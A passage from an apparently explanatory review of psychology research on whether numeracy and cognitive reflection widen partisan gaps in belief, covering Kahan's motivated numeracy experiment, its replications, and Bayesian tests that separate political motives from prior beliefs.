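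Pennycook and his co-authors count a result as support for amplification only if sophistication goes with more acceptance in one party and less in the other, which happened in three of 34 tests. A milder version of the hypothesis requires only that the gap between the parties widen with sophistication, and the relationship between sophistication and belief differed significantly by party on 12 of the 17 topics. Sometimes sophistication went with more acceptance of the science only in the party that welcomed it. On the pay gap, where the researchers treat the conservative answer as the scientific one, sophisticated Republicans were more likely than other Republicans to accept it, while sophistication made no difference among Democrats. On global warming, in the first sample, sophisticated Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to accept the science, while sophistication made no difference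 among Republicans.

The researchers regard this as weak evidence, because a correlation near zero can have many causes. They give acupuncture as an example. The parties did not disagree about it, yet sophistication was correlated with scepticism only among Democrats in the first sample and only among Republicans in the second. So some of the 12 differences are probably due to chance, but the ones for global warming and the pay gap appeared in both samples. The surveys are evidence against the claim that sophistication usually leads partisans away from science, but they do not rule out that it helps them less when the science is unwelcome.

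Yilmaz and Ståhl later gave the same 17 statements to 470 Americans and found that several had changed political association. Acceptance of vaccines and genetically modified foods, for example, was now associated with liberal views, although the original researchers had grouped both with the conservative topics. On a narrower set of science beliefs, more reflective conservatives accepted more science if they highly valued being rational, but less if they valued it little. This result needs confirmation, because it qualifies a broader finding that did not replicate for science beliefs in their second study, namely that reflection helps more when people value rationality.

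### Asking people to think politically

Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 people in the final analyses. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with three arguments that humans are causing harmful climate change and three arguments against. Half were told to view the arguments "through a political lens". If reflective people are better at reasoning in their party's favour, this instruction should have widened the partisan gap most among them.

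Without the instruction, more reflective people were more polarized. In the first experiment, the gap between agreement with congenial and uncongenial arguments was an estimated 25 points larger among people with perfect CRT scores than among those who scored zero. In the second, it was 32 points larger. With the instruction, these differences shrank to about 9 and 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in the second experiment (p = 0.002) but not in the first (p = 0.082).

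This is hard to reconcile with the amplification hypothesis, but the instruction may not have worked as the researchers intended. They suggest that it could have made people notice and suppress their political bias, and reflective people might be better at that. The experiments also don't explain the polarization under ordinary instructions. Reflective people may have started with firmer views about the climate, and other researchers have tested this by measuring those views directly.

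### COVID-19 in three countries

The pandemic let researchers watch a scientific subject become political. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) surveyed 640 to 690 people in each country in March 2020, and new samples of similar size in the UK and the US that December. They asked about falsehoods then circulating, and measured sophistication with the CRT, a numeracy test, a science quiz and the test with randomly generated sentences.

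In March, more sophisticated people believed fewer falsehoods in all three countries, with correlations of −0.34 in Canada, −0.40 in the UK and −0.46 in the US. The relationship was about equally strong for liberals and conservatives, although conservatives believed more falsehoods.

By December the correlation between conservatism and belief in falsehoods had risen from 0.31 to 0.51 in the US, compared with 0.21 in the UK. The researchers had added a 14-question measure of how strongly Americans identified with their party, and with this measure they found that the partisan gap widened somewhat with sophistication. More sophisticated people believed fewer falsehoods in both parties, but the correlation was stronger among strong Democrats (−0.43) than among strong Republicans (−0.21). More sophisticated Democrats also thought the virus more dangerous (0.32), while among strong Republicans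 there was no clear relationship (−0.07). When the researchers used liberal or conservative ideology instead of party identification, the gap in belief in falsehoods did not widen with sophistication.

The researchers suspected that the partisan divide came from the news people trusted. When they controlled for trust in conservative and liberal outlets, the coefficient linking party identification to belief in falsehoods fell from 0.43 to 0.11. The interaction between party and sophistication fell only from 0.11 to 0.08. It was no longer significant, though its confidence interval barely included zero, and the same interaction remained significant for perceived risk. Trust in different news outlets could therefore account for most of the partisan divide, but much less of the additional divide among sophisticated people. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they acknowledge that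 partisanship and trust in the media are hard to separate.

### Why a widening gap does not show biased reasoning

Surveys measure what people believe, not how they came to believe it, and the gap between groups can widen with knowledge even if nobody reasons unfairly. Suppose two newspapers report on a new technology. Each article in one should double a reader's odds that the technology is dangerous, and each article in the other should halve them. Readers of both papers start at 50 per cent, trust their own paper and update correctly. Casual readers, who read one article each, end up at 67 and 33 per cent. Attentive readers, who read three, end up at 89 and 11 per cent. The attentive readers are further apart because they have learned more from different sources.

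Well-informed people are also more likely to know what their own side thinks. A conservative who rarely follows politics may not know that stem cell research divides the parties, and may answer a survey question about it on other grounds. One who follows politics closely knows the conservative position and may adopt it on trust, or just give it as her answer. This would explain why education did not widen the divide over genetically modified foods, on which the parties had not taken sides.

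People who have thought about a subject also tend to hold firmer and more consistent opinions. Those who haven't may misread a question, as some of Kahan's low scorers may have done, or answer almost at random. Random answers make the average difference between two groups look smaller.

Confidence is another possible cause. Drummond and Fischhoff point to earlier surveys in which polarization also increased with how much people thought they knew about science. Skill at interpreting evidence would not explain this pattern, because people who think they know a lot may not have that skill. If education raises confidence faster than knowledge, educated people could take more extreme positions without being any better at defending them.

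Some evidence suggests that educated partisans respond to information. Pennycook and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Sander van der Linden and co-authors in which more educated participants were at first more polarized over climate change than less educated ones. After the experimenters told participants how widely climate scientists agree, people in both parties became more accepting of climate change, whatever their level of education. If educated conservatives were determined to explain away unwelcome evidence, they should have resisted this message.

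Motives could still matter, because people partly choose their sources. In Taber and Lodge's study, knowledgeable students mostly picked arguments from organizations on their own side. Someone who does this for years may evaluate each article fairly and still end up with a one-sided view because her political loyalties influenced what she chose to read.

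## The skin cream and gun control experiment and its replications

Surveys can show that educated partisans disagree about science, but they rarely show whether either side has misread the evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people misread evidence by giving them a small table of figures with one correct interpretation. Some participants read that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of gun control. The most numerate people did best on the skin cream version whatever their politics, but their advantage on the gun control version appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their side. This is probably the best-known experimental evidence for the amplification hypothesis, but most teams that have tried to repeat the experiment have not found the same pattern.

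### A problem with two tempting mistakes

In the skin cream story, medical researchers have developed a new cream for treating rashes. Participants read that new treatments sometimes make rashes worse, and that rashes can also get better or worse on their own. The researchers therefore gave the cream to one group of patients and not to another, and after two weeks they counted how many in each group had got better and how many had got worse. Participants saw the four counts below, but not the percentages.

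| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

They then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, where 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works. This ignores the patients who got better without it. Others look down the first column and see that 223 patients got better with the cream and only 107 without it. This ignores the group sizes, since 298 patients used the cream and only 128 did not. The correct method is to compare rates. With the cream, 223 of 298 patients (74.8 per cent) got better, compared with 107 of 128 (83.6 per cent) without it, so the patients who used the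 cream did worse.

Kahan and his colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. The problem therefore has a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball question.

For the political version, the researchers used the same numbers in a story about a city government deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows of the table now represent cities with and without such a ban, and the columns show whether crime fell or rose over the following year. If crime fell in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban, and in 107 of the 128 without one, a quick reader will think that bans reduce crime, but crime actually fell less often in the cities with a ban.

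The researchers made two versions of each story, skin cream and gun control, by swapping the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

| What happened in the 298 cities with a ban | Easy but wrong answer | Correct answer | Whom the correct answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fell in 223 and rose in 75 | Crime is more likely to fall with a ban | Crime is more likely to rise with a ban | Conservatives |
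| Crime rose in 223 and fell in 75 | Crime is more likely to rise with a ban | Crime is more likely to fall with a ban | Liberals |

In both versions, the easy answer suits one side and the correct answer suits the other.

### The results in 2017

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment in the spring of 2013. They also answered nine numeracy problems and got an average of 3.7 right. Three of the problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, so the score partly measures the habit of checking an intuition.

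Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer. Random guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, which suggests that many of them took the shortcuts.

On the skin cream problem, numeracy made a large difference only near the top of the scale. Among people in the top half for numeracy, 48 per cent answered correctly, compared with 75 per cent of the top tenth, who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems. Liberals and conservatives performed alike at every level of numeracy. On the gun control problem, only 57 per cent of the top tenth answered correctly.

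Kahan and his colleagues then used a statistical model to compare typical liberal Democrats with typical conservative Republicans who had seen the same gun control figures. Among people who had solved three numeracy problems, those whose side the correct answer supported were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those on the other side. Among people who had solved seven, the gap was 45 points. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

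The next table shows where the extra 20 points came from. Each entry is the estimated number of percentage points by which someone who had solved seven numeracy problems was more likely to answer correctly than someone with the same politics who had solved three.

| Political outlook | Gain when the correct answer was congenial | Gain when it was uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
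| Liberal Democrat | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Numeracy helped both sides much more when the correct answer was congenial. This widened the gap, which is the amplification pattern, but the more numerate people were not estimated to be any worse than others at reading uncongenial figures. The result supports the milder form of the hypothesis, that the gap widens, but not Pennycook and Rand's stricter prediction that reflective people should be more likely to accept congenial falsehoods.

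### Checking only the unwelcome answer

The researchers' explanation is that people calculate only when the easy answer is unwelcome. Suppose a numerate liberal and a numerate conservative both see that crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75. The liberal glances at the figures, concludes that the ban worked, and stops there because she would like that to be true. The conservative has the same first impression but dislikes it, so he looks again, works out the rates and finds the right answer. If the column headings are swapped, the liberal looks again instead. A less numerate conservative may dislike the first impression just as much, but he can't find what is wrong with it.

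Kahan and his colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that partisans gave their side's answer without looking at the numbers. If so, less numerate people, who also know which answer their side prefers, would have done as well as more numerate people when that answer was correct. They did considerably worse, so at least some of the more numerate people must have been doing the arithmetic.

The numerate conservative in the example answers correctly and doesn't distort anything. He is biased only in choosing when to check, unlike the usual picture of a clever person who invents excuses for a bad position. Kunda described something similar in people who answered as lawyers for the green car company and used a base rate that others ignored.

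But people might also check an answer because it surprises them, whether or not it threatens their group. One unexpected result suggests they do. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points (±12) more likely to answer correctly when the figures showed crime rising with a ban than when they showed it falling. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. If expectations affected everyone's reading of the table, they may also explain part of the partisan gap, because liberals and conservatives expect gun control to have different effects.

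### How precise the original estimate was

The sample was large for a psychology experiment, but it contained few highly numerate people. The top tenth in numeracy came to about 110 people, or roughly 28 in each of the four versions. Dividing them by political outlook leaves about 14 liberals and 14 conservatives per version. The percentage of correct answers in a group of 14 has a margin of error of around 26 points.

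The statistical model reduces this problem by using everyone's answers, but it requires assuming that the effect of numeracy follows a smooth curve. "Low" numeracy here means three correct answers, only slightly below the average of 3.7, while "high" means seven, which was in the top tenth. The comparison is therefore between nearly average people and very numerate people, and it provides little evidence about people who struggle with numbers.

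The estimate of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so the data are compatible with anything from about 4 to 36 points. In the underlying regression, the coefficient that tests whether numeracy helped the two sides differently in the two gun control versions has a z-score of 2.17 (p ≈ 0.03). The evidence that numeracy gave no advantage with uncongenial figures is even weaker. For liberals, the estimated gain was 11 points, and the margin of error includes gains of up to 31.

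Kahan and his colleagues write in their appendix that the sample was large enough to detect small effects, such as a correlation of 0.10. This is true of a simple correlation across all 1,111 people. But their main finding is an interaction among the half of the sample who saw the gun control figures, and detecting an interaction takes far more people.

Imprecise studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With a margin of error of 16 points, an estimate must exceed 16 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 5 points, a study like this would usually miss it, and any significant estimate in the right direction would be more than three times the true difference. So even if numeracy does widen the gap, a replication would probably find a smaller effect than the original.

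### The first failed replication and the argument about samples

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave each participant several problems of the kind Kahan had used. They reported that people were generally better at interpreting figures that agreed with their beliefs, but that the more numerate were not more biased. When participants saw competing interpretations of the data before answering, highly numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman concluded that numerate people were biased when they came up with their own answer, but not when they evaluated reasons that someone else gave them. This is compatible with Kahan's mechanism, because a person who stops too early when she likes her first answer may still recognize a better one when she sees it.

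Kahan objected to the claim that his finding had failed to replicate. *Failure of failure to replicate*, a 2018 post on a statistics blog, reproduces an email in which he told the two researchers that their study differed from his in important ways, including the number of participants and how much they varied in numeracy and ideology.

Brandt set out the problem in more detail in a guest post on Kahan's blog. The study had 66 participants, all students, and only 1 per cent of them (about one person) were conservative. An experiment can't show that numeracy affects liberals and conservatives differently if it has almost no conservatives. Students are also likely to have a narrower range of numeracy than the public. Ballarini and Sloman had argued that giving each person several problems made the study more powerful. Brandt replied that this helps when comparing problems, but not when comparing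 kinds of people. He thought the study was a useful test of ways to reduce bias, but that it provided little evidence about whether Kahan's result was real.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters also published a reply in 2017, *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are greatly exaggerated*. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) summarizes their argument: a fair test needs a large sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans, and the failures to replicate may have come from small groups of people who were easy to recruit.

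### Larger studies and other countries

Ballarini and Sloman's study was too small to settle much, but later ones were larger. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the original task with about 3,000 people, nearly three times as many as Kahan had. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. They found no general tendency for the political divide to grow with numeracy, though Stagnaro and his colleagues class the results as mixed rather than a clear failure to replicate.

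Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) applied the task to the pandemic in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In the week before the 2020 presidential election, they showed 1,500 Americans a skin cream table and a table about COVID-19. For most participants, the second table concerned lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. The researchers expected Republicans to do better when, for example, the figures showed that masks increased infections, and Democrats to do better when they showed the opposite. The parties did not differ significantly on any topic, and numeracy did not change this.

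This result is weaker evidence against Kahan's theory than it seems, because there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen. Numeracy was also unrelated to accuracy on the COVID-19 problems, so people may not have used their mathematical skills on them. The researchers also had to guess which answers each party would welcome. They assumed that Democrats would be more suspicious of a vaccine, because Kamala Harris had expressed doubts about one that the Trump administration might release, but some Democrats may not have been suspicious.

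Many participants seem to have answered based on what they expected. A control version asked whether a dry cough was more common in COVID-19 patients than in flu patients. When the figures showed that it was, 84 per cent answered correctly. When the figures showed that it was less common, 91 per cent got it wrong. A dry cough had no obvious political meaning, so the errors probably came from what people already believed about the disease.

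Stagnaro and his colleagues count ten independent replication attempts before their own, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. Two of the ten are studies of payment for accuracy and of fast and slow thinking. The table lists the other eight, and its last column mostly follows how Stagnaro and his colleagues classified the results.

| Study | People and subject | Did the gap widen with numeracy? |
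|---|---|---|
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students, several numerical problems each | No |
| Nurse and Grant (2020) | Australians, risks from climate change | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues (2020) | Politically charged figures, with attention to how hard the problems were | No |
| Connor and colleagues (2020) | Western Europeans | No |
| Persson and colleagues | About 3,000 people, the original task | Mixed, with no general effect |
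| Lind and colleagues (2022) | Swedes, refugees and crime | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans, COVID-19 | No, and no partisan gap |
| Guay and Johnston (2022) | Liberals and conservatives compared | Mixed |

A simple count gives a study of 66 students the same weight as one of 3,000 people. It also mixes direct repetitions with studies that changed the country and the subject. For instance, Lind and his colleagues divided Swedes by whether their outlook was national or global, not by party. They found the usual gap, with globally minded people better at reading figures that showed crime falling as refugees arrived, and nationally minded people better at reading figures that showed it rising. But more numerate people did not seem more biased, and may have been less biased. The success in Australia shows that the original pattern can appear elsewhere, though one success in ten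 attempts is a discouraging record for an effect as large as 20 points.

Guay and Johnston were mainly interested in whether conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than liberals. According to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined their work, the pair found little evidence of this, which agrees with Kahan's results.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique of Kahan's proposed mechanism, calls the science "hardly settled" in a footnote. That seems fair for the period before 2023, when most of the evidence was against the finding but nobody had yet repeated the experiment on the kind of sample Kahan and Peters had asked for.

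### A test on a representative sample

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed their experiment to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people through AmeriSpeak, a panel whose organizers select members at random from the American population instead of relying on volunteers. They also consulted one of the original authors, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. They preregistered the study and ran it in January 2022.

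The researchers assigned each participant one of five topics that had strongly divided Democrats and Republicans in earlier testing: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants first gave their position on the topic and answered nine numeracy problems. They then read about a study that compared cities with and without a relevant policy, and interpreted a table with the same numbers as the one in the original experiment.

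People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by about the same amount whether the correct answer suited their politics (coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). The estimated interaction between numeracy and whether the answer suited their politics was 0.002 (p = 0.94), and it was close to zero among both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

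The confidence interval printed for the overall effect of numeracy, 0.035 to 0.077, is probably a misprint, because it doesn't contain the estimate of 0.111. The comparison between the two coefficients doesn't rely on that interval.

These results fit a constant gap, with numerate people making fewer mistakes but favouring their own side as much as everyone else did. Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore reject the idea that reasoning ability magnifies political bias, though they accept that some form of motivated reasoning exists. The gap hardly shrank, to 8.1 points, when they accounted for people's prior beliefs about the topic.

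Gun control allows the closest comparison with the 2017 study. The gap was 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and 2 points, which was not statistically significant, among those above it. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Taxation was the only topic on which the gap seemed to widen with numeracy, and that result was not significant either (p = 0.069). With five topics tested, two such results in opposite directions are weak evidence that numeracy either widens or narrows the gap.

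The new study was twice as large as the original only when all five topics are combined. About 470 people would have seen its gun control figures, compared with about 555 in the 2017 study. A defender of the original finding could therefore argue that, on gun control alone, this is one moderate-sized study against another. But Kahan's theory covers any topic on which opinions have come to signal group membership, including the other four. If it holds only for gun control, and only in 2013, it explains much less than Kahan hoped.

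This experiment makes the objection about samples much harder to sustain. Its sample had the range of people that Kahan and Peters wanted, and participants showed a partisan gap, so they were not indifferent to the topics. More numerate participants also did better, which the COVID-19 study did not find, so people were using their skills on the problem.

### Studies from 2024

In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel asked people to judge two fictitious climate studies. Participants favoured the study that agreed with them. More numerate people treated the two studies more evenly overall, but numeracy had no significant effect on how far people leaned towards their own side. A Bayesian analysis of that effect, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, was inconclusive.

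Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, repeated both the skin cream and gun control problems with 1,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They registered their plan after collecting and analysing data from 429 participants, so it offers less protection than usual against choosing a convenient analysis. Numeracy did not significantly widen the political divide (p = 0.234). When they analysed the gun control versions separately, the divide was smaller among more numerate people if the correct answer was that crime rose with a ban, and did not differ significantly with numeracy if the correct answer was that crime fell.

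The sample was not ideal, because Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 53 per cent to 21 per cent and politics was only weakly correlated with opinions about gun control (0.24). If many conservatives had no strong objection to a ban, figures in its favour would not have threatened them. Yu and Opfer suggest that replications may have produced different results because party predicts opinions about guns better in some samples than in others.

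When they replaced party with each person's prior attitude, they did find that the gap widened with numeracy. They had not planned this analysis, and the gap also widened with numeracy for skin cream, which is hard to explain by loyalty to a political group. Stagnaro and his colleagues had looked for the same effect of prior beliefs and did not find it (p = 0.80).

In Yu and Opfer's sample, more numerate people were more accurate when the correct answer was "increase", as expected, but less accurate when it was "decrease", for skin cream as well as guns. This implies that less numerate people tended to answer "decrease" whatever the figures showed. "Decrease" was the first of the two options in the gun control question, so some of them may have been clicking without reading. If so, it would be risky to draw conclusions from this sample about how numeracy affects reasoning, in either direction.

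Yu and Opfer call for a meta-analysis combining the results of all the studies, which could test whether the effect depends on how closely party and opinion are linked. In their own experiment, half of the participants first saw the figures as two bars of equal length, shaded to show the proportion of increases and decreases, so that they could compare the rates by eye. Accuracy rose from 43 per cent with the table to 56 per cent with the bars. The bars helped about equally with skin cream and gun control, but people who saw them still did better when the correct answer matched what they already believed.

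## Telling political motives apart from prior beliefs

A supporter of gun control may doubt a study because she dislikes its conclusion. Or she may doubt it because she has read enough about guns to think the conclusion unlikely, in which case she would doubt it even if she didn't care about the answer. Most experiments on how people rate evidence can't distinguish between these two explanations.

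Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the difficulty of separating political motives from prior beliefs to the two standard experimental designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary the conclusion, so that some readers welcome it and others don't. In "party cues", they vary whether the endorsement comes from the reader's own side or the other side. Random assignment makes the groups alike beforehand. But to attribute a difference in ratings to motive, researchers must also assume that what they varied affected ratings only through motive, which statisticians call the excludability assumption. Changing the conclusion violates this assumption because it also changes how well the study fits what readers already believe.

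Kahan's experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) has this problem. A liberal who already thought climate sceptics were closed-minded had some reason to doubt a test on which they did better, even if she felt no political loyalty. The gun control table is less open to this objection because a reader's opinion of handgun bans has no bearing on what the figures show, though it could still affect when she stops checking them.

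### How a fair reader can show a gap

Suppose a reader thinks a study of some policy has a 0.5 probability of being sound. Sound studies reach the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 50 per cent, no better than chance. From what she has read before, she thinks the policy has a 0.9 probability of working.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a policy works and thinks a study of it is equally likely to be sound or unsound. She expects a sound study to be right 90% of the time and an unsound one to favour the policy half the time. A sound study will favour the policy if the policy works and the study is right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the policy fails and the study is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which gives a total probability of 0.82. If the study she reads is favourable, the probability that it is sound is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50), or 0.62. If it is unfavourable, the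 probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or 0.26. She rates the two studies very differently, although their methods are the same and she has no wish for the policy to work.

The table repeats the calculation for a reader with no opinion and for one who is nearly certain. The last column gives the probability each reader should assign, after reading an unfavourable study, to the policy working.

| Prior belief that the policy works | Favourable study is sound | Unfavourable study is sound | Gap | Belief after an unfavourable study |
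|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

The gap grows as the prior gets firmer. Well-informed people often hold firmer priors, so their ratings could be further apart than other people's even without a political motive. Reflection might also widen the gap, because it takes some thought to see that a surprising result is a reason to suspect the study. A reader who misses this will rate both studies at 0.5. Either way, fair reasoning would produce the pattern that the amplification hypothesis predicts.

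This defence gets weaker as readers learn more about a study's methods. If the reader with a prior of 0.9 had examined the methods and was already 95 per cent sure that they were sound, her two ratings would be 0.97 and 0.87. Lord and colleagues' students had read about each study's methods, so a large gap between their ratings is harder to excuse than a gap between ratings of two headlines. But the students weren't experts in criminology, and they may reasonably have been unsure of their own judgement of the methods.

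### What a motive has to change

Kahan had already proposed a way to separate motive from prior belief in a 2015 blog post, *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies her prior odds on a claim by the weight of the evidence. This weight is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. On Kahan's criterion, reasoning is politically motivated only if a person's political outlook changes the weight she gives the evidence. To test for this, researchers should show everyone the same piece of evidence, vary only its apparent political significance, and see whether people adjust the weight they give it to suit their side.

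The criterion disqualifies several common tests. In one, researchers check whether people keep their opinion after reading opposing evidence, but someone with a strong prior can give the evidence its full weight and still keep the same opinion. She may also have heard the argument before and already taken it into account. In another, researchers give people separate arguments for and against a policy and compare the reactions, but one argument may simply be better. Taber and Lodge's experiments are open to this last objection, despite their pretests.

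In the worked example, an unfavourable result has a probability of 0.7 if the policy fails (the average of 0.9 and 0.5) and 0.3 if it works, so the likelihood ratio is 7 to 3 whatever the reader's prior. The reader who first gave the policy a 0.9 chance of working should therefore lower that to 0.79, even though she thinks the study is probably unsound. Her prior affects how she rates the study's quality but not the weight she gives it. This is why it is risky to use ratings of quality as a measure of weight, as researchers including Kahan have often done. Kahan's criterion seems right, but his CRT experiment doesn't clearly meet it.

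People in real experiments have also criticised evidence while moving their beliefs towards it. In 1987 Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than men or women who drank little, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* Guess and Coppock's participants similarly disparaged studies of the death penalty but moved their views slightly towards the findings.

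A reader with no political motive can still go wrong by counting her prior twice. Suppose she uses her confidence in the policy to mark the unfavourable study down from 0.5 to 0.26, then uses the 0.26 to decide how far the result should move her. The likelihood ratio falls from about 2.3 to 1.5, and her confidence falls only to 0.85 instead of 0.79. She also marks a favourable study up because it agrees with her, then counts it at the higher mark as new support for what she already thought. After one study of each kind, which ought to cancel out, she will have gone from 0.90 to about 0.95. An opponent who started at 0.10 and reasoned in the same way would be at about 0.05, so balanced evidence would have moved them further apart even though neither wanted a particular answer.

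So a prior can justify a low rating without making everything that follows from the rating rational. A prior also can't make an unfavourable study count as support. In the example, an unfavourable result lowers every reader's confidence, if only slightly. But in 1979, supporters of the death penalty said that reading the full account of the anti-deterrence study had left them more in favour.

Kahan calls it confirmation bias when a person's prior sets the weight she gives to evidence. If the prior sets it entirely, no evidence will change her mind, and if only partly, she will learn more slowly than she should. But he thinks much of what looks like confirmation bias in politics is really motivated reasoning, because political loyalty produces both the prior and the weight. The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar subjects, on which people have little or no prior but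 may still sense which answer suits their group. He cites his own research on nanotechnology, in which partisans split over something new to them. This gives his view some support, although someone who has never heard of nanotechnology may still have general beliefs about whether industry can be trusted with new inventions.

### Measuring people against Bayes' rule

*Bayesian or biased?* measured how far people's beliefs moved instead of using ratings of quality. One study recruited 501 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and another recruited 1,004. Each participant judged 16 political claims from fact-checking websites. Half the claims were flattering to Democrats and half to Republicans, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false claims. One true claim was that average wages had risen during Barack Obama's last four years in office. One false claim was that only 10 cents of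 every dollar from the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes.

Participants first gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that a claim was true. This measured their prior belief about that specific claim rather than about politics in general. They then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. After going through all 16 claims, they judged each one again without being reminded of their first answer or the signal.

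Because the researchers knew each person's prior and the reliability of the signal, they could calculate what that person should believe after seeing it. Someone who starts at 60 per cent and sees TRUE should move to 75 per cent, so an answer of 80 is 5 points too high. A politically biased person would overreact to welcome signals and underreact to unwelcome ones.

Participants also took a seven-question CRT that included four questions requiring no arithmetic. Higher scorers tended to end up closer to the correct belief. The rank correlation between CRT score and average error, in points, was −0.20 in the first study and −0.18 in the second. When the researchers measured error as a ratio instead, the correlations were much weaker (−0.06 and −0.07), and only the second was statistically significant.

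The results on political bias need more careful interpretation. The table shows how much further people moved in the direction of the signal, relative to the correct belief, for each additional CRT question they answered correctly.

| Study | Unwelcome signals | Welcome signals | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (501 people) | −0.76 points | 0.98 points | 0.046 |
| Second (1,004 people) | 0.47 points | 1.50 points | 0.010 |

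In both studies, more reflective people responded more strongly to welcome signals relative to unwelcome ones. From the lowest to the highest score on the reflection test, the gap between the two responses shifted toward welcome signals by about 12 points in the first study and 7 in the second. This shift was also significant when the researchers used ratios. Taken alone, these results suggest that reflection amplifies ideological bias.

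But low scorers moved too far after unwelcome signals and not far enough after welcome ones, as if biased against their own party. High scorers responded to both about equally. The gap between responses to welcome and unwelcome signals therefore rose with scores from below zero to roughly zero, and Tappin and colleagues reasonably decline to call that increase a political bias.

The researchers suspect that the low scorers' apparent bias against their own side came from careless answers. A person who rates a flattering claim at 85 has 15 points of the scale above her and 85 below. If her second answer is partly random, it will usually be lower, and she will seem to have turned against her party. Ratings of unflattering claims start low and drift upwards for the same reason. The researchers also ran a version of the first study with the signals hidden, and CRT scores no longer predicted who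 came closer to the benchmark. So high scorers did better because they made better use of the signals, not merely because their answers were steadier.

In the second study, participants knew only that signals were right more often than not, and had to estimate how reliable they were. Someone who starts at 70 per cent, sees TRUE and thinks signals are 80 per cent reliable should move to about 90 per cent. If she thinks they are 55 per cent reliable, she should move only to 74 per cent. Using each participant's own estimate makes the benchmark fairer to individuals, but it weakens the study as a test of Kahan's theory. If a participant lowered her estimate after a run of unwelcome signals, the benchmark would be calculated as if her lower estimate were correct, even though Kahan says the bias lies in that estimate. The first study tests his criterion better because everyone in it had the same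 reliability figure.

The second study also asked people whether they thought each signal was accurate. Tappin and colleagues report that these ratings replicated Kahan's finding that people with high CRT scores are the most polarized in how they evaluate new information. If so, the same people gave polarized ratings even though their beliefs were not biased. The two results are compatible, because a person who is 80 per cent sure of a claim, and knows that signals are right two times in three, should think a TRUE signal has an 89 per cent chance of being accurate and a FALSE signal only a 33 per cent chance.

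It is hard to say how far the finding extends. A one-word signal, unlike an article or a table of figures, gives a skilled arguer nothing to criticize. The claims were partisan, but none concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control, and participants showed little political bias whatever their CRT score, so there was little bias for reflection to increase. Judging 16 claims in a row may also have encouraged consistency, and earlier research suggests that repeated tasks help able people more than others to follow the rules of good reasoning.

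### Controlling for what people already believe

In three studies published as *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand returned to the usual design but also asked people what they already believed about the facts in question. They then controlled for those beliefs statistically. If sophistication magnifies political motives, party identity should still have a larger effect on sophisticated people after this adjustment.

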